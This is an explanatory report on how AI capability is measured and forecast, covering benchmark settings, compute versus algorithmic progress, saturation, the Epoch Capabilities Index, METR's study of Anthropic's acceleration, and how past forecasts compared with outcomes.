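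Extra computation raises scores more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much higher token limits than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large limits, so a test that keeps an old, small limit can understate progress.

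### Scaffolds

A scaffold can let a model search files, run code, see the error and try again. The UK AI Security Institute compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the best systems that outside developers had built around them. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%. The institute doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A model that solved 40% of the tasks in the basic scaffold would solve about 56% in the best one if the increase is relative, or about 80% if it is in percentage points.

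The effect was large on either reading. A new model in a basic scaffold scored lower than the previous generation's best system. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because newer models depend less on the scaffold or because scores were approaching the test's maximum. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra still did far better in the scaffold that preserved its reasoning.

### One model, two scores

Smaller choices in how a test is run can also change the score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings, such as the prompt. The company that serves a model can also affect its score, because some providers cut answers short or return errors that count as failures. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing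 the scaffold alone moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The number of attempts can matter even more. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam and counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. Their reported gains imply these average scores:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| First submission only | About 24% |
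| Any submission, with no feedback | About 33% |
| Any submission, with the model told whether each was correct | About 50% |

The models and questions are the same in all three rows. The 50% is useful for estimating what a model can achieve when something can check its answers, as a test suite does for code. It is little help in estimating what a user will get from asking a question that nobody else can answer, because that user can't tell the model when to stop.

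Developers also change their test settings between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off, then turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6. The rise in scores across these releases therefore reflects changes in both the model and the test. To measure the improvement in the model alone, a tester has to run the old and new models with the same tools, number of attempts and token limit, preferably at several token limits. Giving each model its best available scaffold instead measures how much the best complete system has improved.

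### Computation or better methods?

Researchers usually measure better methods by how much less training computation a model needs each year to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls to a third, methods have improved threefold. The main estimates vary widely:

| Source | Improvement per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | About 3× | Prices for using open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
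| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6×, with a range of 1× to 50× | Scores on 38 benchmarks and training computation |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | About 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50× | One researcher's judgement of the evidence, including later training |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | About 60× | Least computation used by any model to reach each level |

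Combining these figures with the growth in computation gives a rough split. If computation grows fivefold a year and methods improve by a factor g, the share of progress due to computation, on a logarithmic scale, is

log 5 / (log 5 + log g)

Training compute's share of the combined gain from compute and better methods is 59% if methods improve threefold a year and 41% if they improve tenfold. Epoch AI's interval for that yearly improvement is 2× to 50×, over which compute's share falls from 70% to 29%, so the evidence doesn't establish whether compute or methods contributed more.

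Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give computation a much larger role. Using data on 809 models, they attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance on MMLU-Pro to training computation. Their main comparison is between Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and GPT-4.5, from 2025, which used about 5,000 times as much computation. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, consistent with the lower estimates in the table.

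The 80% to 90% figure probably overstates computation's role in the whole rise since 2021. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, and the computation figures for some large models, including GPT-4.5, are outside estimates. Llama 2 70B is also a weak starting point, because GPT-4 was already available and scored far higher on MMLU. The growth in computation would have been much smaller if measured from GPT-4.

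Some methods help more as training runs get larger. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less computation than an older type of network in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The study estimates that most of the measured improvement in methods between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and text. If so, much of the apparent progress in methods came from applying two ideas at a larger scale, and crediting it to methods or computation alone makes little sense. The estimate is uncertain because it extends results from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

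Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data contributed more than new algorithms. Developers now filter web text heavily and add material written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. This could explain how capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation. These practices also make the estimates harder to interpret, because data chosen to resemble a test can raise the score on that test more than it improves the underlying ability.

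## Putting many tests on one scale to measure the rate of progress

Each test described so far covers only part of the period from 2021 to 2026. MMLU distinguished between the leading models until about 2024, Humanity's Last Exam did not exist until 2025, and the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. To measure how fast models improved over the whole period, researchers have to put many tests on one scale.

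### How often tests saturate

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the maximum and the differences between their scores could be due to chance. If the differences could be due to chance but the scores are not near the maximum, they call it stagnated, because it could still distinguish between better models later.

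To measure saturation, they compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S falls from 1 toward 0 as the gap grows relative to that error. Suppose the best score is 94.5% and the fifth best is 92.8%, roughly the spread of leading scores on GPQA Diamond in mid-2026. The method gives a standard error of 9.2 points, so R is 0.18 and S is 0.97.

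Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. Benchmarks often saturate quickly. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. The eight benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as the public ones, but eight is too few to settle whether keeping questions private slows saturation.

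The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to use the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, which treats GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as 14 and MMLU's 14,079 as 119. This overstates the role of chance. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though their order changed little. The formula also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models tied at 30% would count as saturated. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate of how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models, and some of those may still be far from solved.

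### How the capability index works

Epoch AI explains that a single test can compare models only while their scores are between its floor and its ceiling. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard test, and a good model and an excellent one both score near 100% on an easy one. Models now pass through the range in between quickly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number per model. It adapts item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues introduced the formula:

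score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, measured on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while the index estimates it from models' scores.

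With α = 1, equal steps in capability produce very unequal steps in the score:

| C − D | Expected score | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | – |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |

If models improved by exactly one unit a year, someone watching this test alone would see progress speed up and then slow down. The slowdown in the last rows comes from the test, because capability rose by the same amount each time.

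A test's slope determines how long it stays useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 index points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. Leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year. At that rate, they would cross the range in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in about two and a half years on WeirdML, so neither test could measure their progress over five years.

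Two models that took different tests can be compared if a third model took both. Suppose that both tests have a slope of 1 and that the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. Model B also scores 27% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is 3. If Model C scores 73% on the harder test, its capability is 4, which is four units above Model A's.

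Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a 90% interval for each model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old common-sense test to zero, which gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65. The current index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% better, just as 15°C isn't 50% hotter than 10°C.

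### The pace since 2023

Most of the scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The last is from Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026).

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
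| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The earlier rate relies partly on very uncertain estimates for models from before 2023. In September 2026 the group divided the models by type instead of by date and found a rise of 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others.

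Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change of pace was more than a pattern noticed after the fact. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record, including a straight line, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. It then tested how well each curve predicted the following six months, added another data point and repeated the process. The analysis covered four measures: the index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML.

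On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the analysis supports a speed-up but not a precise rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for, and it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

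Fable 5.2's score of 174 is weak evidence of a further acceleration, because it is only one model and its score is still just inside the range predicted by the existing trend. The reasoning-model trend, which Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of that trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

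Stronger evidence of a recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computation and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

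The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. An unofficial summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

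The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check using only the first and last model in each period:

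| | February 2024 | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 | Points a year, before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 126.5 | 146.9 | 174 | 13 and 24 | 1.9 |
| Best model from any developer | 126.5 | 150.3 | 174 | 15 and 22 | 1.5 |

These ratios are close to METR's, and they suggest another reason for the difference, which is that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Anthropic was more than three points behind OpenAI in autumn 2025 and had taken the lead by November 2026. The ratios are sensitive to the last data point, and fall to 1.7 and 1.2 if the check ends with Fable 5 in June 2026 instead.

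Unreleased models also affected METR's result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent internal models were added. The results from public models alone could instead mean that scores jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate.

METR is more tentative about the cause. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, progress without AI assistance would be about 1.2 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October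 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that METR gave no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

Outsiders can't judge how good METR's evidence on the cause was. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

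Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerns scores on well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

### Adding people to the scale

Epoch AI's index includes only models. Other researchers have extended the method to people by treating each group of people as if it were another model and entering its published test scores. Their first version, on Ho and colleagues' original scale, had a single axis:

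| Group | Capability | Comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalists, such as scientists outside their own field | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Above every model in the data |

By this measure, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. But the human groups rank in this order only because the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, which count as difficult because models did badly on them. The experts mostly took difficult science tests and scored lower on them.

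There was also little human data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The top performers in the technical set had two, one from a single player on the photograph-locating test GeoBench and one from the olympiad gold medallist who got 90% on 20 MATH problems. A position of 4.53 based on those two scores can't be at all precise.

In August 2026 the researchers replaced the single axis with four. Each model or group of people has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each ability. With d for difficulty and g for the chance level, the expected score is

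g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The first covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, the second covers science tests and FrontierMath, the third covers agentic work, meaning long tasks such as those in the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro, and the fourth covers older question-answering tests. This version was far better than the single-axis version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

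The table for this calculation is only 6% full. The average model or human group has about six scores, and many combinations of abilities and weights explain them equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and nudged each new release in a model family to be better than the last. After that, all ten runs found the same axes, but they still disagreed about where to put people:

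| Skill | Best models in six runs | Best models in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Above every human tier | The same |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, about level with skilled generalists, below experts | Below average people |
| Agentic work | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every human tier |

The two sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so reporting only the majority result would make the positions on puzzles and agentic work look far more certain than they are. The experts' lead on puzzles also depends a good deal on the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists, since few experts have taken puzzle tests.

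The science result is stable but hard to take literally. It puts every model since 2023 above the human tiers, although GPT-4 was far behind the experts on GPQA Diamond that year. The direct comparisons on GPQA are better evidence of when models overtook experts. People rank above models on the fourth axis, but only because no frontier model has been run on the tests that define it.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

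A chart of AI progress needs something on its vertical axis. In 2026 a critic of the index and the time horizon argued that neither belongs there if the chart is to show how fast AI capability is growing. The argument has six premises:

1. Claims about the rate of progress need a scale on which every unit is the same amount. Temperature has such a scale, because a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C.
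2. Test scores are not a scale of this kind for ability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.
3. The index gets equal units by assumption. The logistic function makes the step from 50% to 73% equal to the step from 88% to 95%, but other S-shaped curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. If every test could have its own curve, the data would fix little more than the models' order.
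4. People choose tests that separate the models of the day. Many tests of reasoning appeared in 2024, just as reasoning models did, and tests released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The acceleration could partly reflect a shift towards the new models' strengths.
5. The time horizon does not confirm the acceleration independently. METR joined a collection of very short tasks to a collection of longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where they meet.
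6. Even a perfect scale of success on test questions would measure ability only indirectly, and nobody knows how one translates into the other.

The critic concludes that such measurements can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

The time horizon shows why the choice of scale matters. By the critic's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. In hours, that step was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only a little over one doubling out of about 14 since GPT-2. The data don't show which scale reflects the growth in ability.

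Replacing the logistic function with the normal curve, a common alternative, shows how much the third premise matters in practice. The three equal logistic steps from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% become steps of 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49. Steady progress on the logistic scale therefore looks like a mild slowdown on the normal scale, with the last step 20% smaller than the first. A distortion of that size would not make constant progress look like a doubling of speed, and the critic accepts that the choice of curve leaves the broad picture much the same.

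The fourth premise raises a more serious objection to the acceleration of 2024. The formula estimates each test's slope and allows for it, so steeper tests do not automatically inflate the index. But the formula also assumes that easy and hard tests measure the same ability. If the newer tests lean towards mathematics and programming, models that are good at those will rise faster on the index. WeirdML's steady trend fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's. The safest reading of the 8 and 15 points a year is that models began to improve faster on the kinds of test researchers were using, which is still a substantial finding.

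The objection is weaker against METR's comparison, because most of the baseline period (March 2024 to October 2025) came after reasoning models appeared. It still partly applies, since Anthropic's internal tests may also have changed and outsiders can't inspect them.

### Rankings and trends

The index still does well at ranking models, which requires only the order to be right. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. Because METR constructed its measure separately, this result suggests that the index is probably more than an average of the quirks of particular tests, although both measures consist largely of technical tasks.

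Small differences in rank mean little. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, but their intervals overlapped almost completely. A single number also can't show where a model is stronger or weaker. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted and worse on GeoBench, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. For someone choosing a model to repair software, a programming test score is a better guide than the index.

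For trends, the index is easiest to defend as a summary of test scores. A rise from 140 to 150 corresponds to an expected increase from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Anyone can check these predictions by running a new model on the two tests, whether or not an index point is a true unit of ability.

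## What forecasters predicted and what happened

Forecasts recorded in advance show how surprising the rise in scores was to informed people at the time, which is hard to judge in hindsight. The most useful forecasts give a range as well as a central figure. If a group's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about one outcome in ten should fall outside them.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested computer vision.

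| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The two vision results were inside the intervals, and one of them was lower than forecast.

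MATH was the bigger surprise. The forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had thought remarkably high, and Google's Minerva model almost reached it three years early. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the record on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the forecast for 2022 would have been too high. A single date is therefore a poor test of a forecast when scores move in jumps, but a day's delay would not have changed the comparison with the 2025 forecast.

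The forecasters may not have tried hard, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

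Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters gave a reasonable range for MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt had guessed how many points different improvements might add on MATH, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, but had left out training on more text.

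### Superforecasters and AI specialists

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

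| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they too thought each one unlikely. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all four, so the misses are not independent evidence.

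Some of the superforecasters' early forecasts were out of date. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt attributes this to the forecasters missing Minerva's result, which came out around the time first-round forecasts were due.

The climate questions suggest that specialists may have done better on the AI questions because they tend to be optimistic about their own field. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the climate specialists were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

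The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. Individual forecasters in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The median of many forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but still didn't beat continuing the trend.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, explains why a good record from always predicting "no change" can be misleading. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to occur, and until then someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Predicting no change could similarly do well on slow-moving questions but fail badly on a benchmark where scores jump from 7% to 50%.

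*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021. That analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters tended to overestimate the speed of AI progress rather than underestimate it.

### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had adjusted their expectations. The website AI Digest asked 421 of them to predict the best AI scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, which raised some of the starting scores.

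| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling of about 90%. Scores did get that high, but later than forecast, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 95.0% in June 2026.

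The respondents were not typical of experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate. The respondents as a whole were less accurate outside benchmarks. They forecast combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

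The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, whose questions resolve at the end of December 2026. Two markets on Manifold, a play-money betting site, copy questions from the survey, and their March odds have held up well so far. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* gave its highest odds, 29%, to a score between 170 and 175, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* put the median at just under four months, and Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

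### Forecasts of time horizons

In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast a METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the trend of 2019 to 2025 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. Her forecast looked too low within weeks. After the 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

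METR's November result of about one working week suggests that the January forecast was too low and the March one may be too high. If a working week means 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give 50 hours at the end of December counting from METR's report, or 80 hours counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September. The comparison is loose because Kinniment and colleagues used a new set of tasks.

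Forecasts can be too low for one model and too high for another. In February 2026, one analyst's Twitter followers predicted average time horizons of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's first measurements were 14.5 and 6.5 hours, according to akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*. METR later revised the Opus 4.6 figure to 12 hours. The followers also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

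The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for the stricter 80% horizon, which started at 1.5 hours on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The expert forecast implies doubling about every seven months. That is close to the 196-day doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025, but about half as fast as the 3.6-month doubling time it reported in November. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

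Cotra also made ten forecasts in January about specific feats. She gave five about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five harder ones about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. AI systems had solved the hardest olympiad problem, an 80% forecast, and had arguably produced results good enough for a top journal, a 20% one. No AI had clearly organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, an 80% forecast, and none was close to organising a wedding. Overall, she judged that the feats were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

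### Extending a line and extending an S-curve

The simplest way to forecast general progress is to extend a straight line on a capability index:

C(t) = C₀ + r × (t − t₀)

Ho and colleagues modeled the best model's capability as a straight line rising 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the current index, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 points. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 166 for November 2026, or 170 at the top of the interval. The actual score was 174. The conversion is rough, but the forecast seems to have been too low.

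Extrapolating a trend fails when its rate changes, and the trend alone doesn't show when that will happen. Forecasters can try to predict the change from its causes instead. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Small errors in the rate also grow when a forecaster converts the index into something more concrete. Ho and colleagues estimated that the time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C). If r is wrong by 0.1 units a year, C is wrong by 0.3 units after three years, and the horizon is wrong by a factor of

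e^(3.69 × 0.3) ≈ 3

Their projection for October 2028 was a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The horizon could also stop being a useful scale. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, while a project that takes months usually splits into smaller pieces. If a model can divide a project and complete 80-hour pieces of it, it may be able to do far longer projects, and its horizon could rise sharply without much new ability. She doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

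For a single test, the usual method is to fit an S-curve like the one in the capability index, with time in place of capability. If s is the score as a fraction, the curve becomes a straight line in the logarithm of the odds:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k × (t − t₅₀)

Here t₅₀ is the date when the score passes 50% and k sets the steepness. Two scores are enough to estimate both, but the forecast may be poor. On MATH, the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% between August 2021 and June 2022 was a gain of 2.6 on this scale. Another gain of 2.6 would have brought the score to 93% in June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%.

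The method would have been even less useful in 2021. Scores near zero fit both gentle and steep curves, so they give little indication of when scores will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of new tests for the same reason, since few models have done well on them yet. The curve also needs a maximum score, which can be below 100% if some questions are faulty.

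### Forecasts still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also included questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI specialists gave it 9%.

In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The public said 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months and in autumn 2027 if it doubled every seven. The experts therefore either expected a marked slowdown or doubted that METR's trend would hold for such long tasks.

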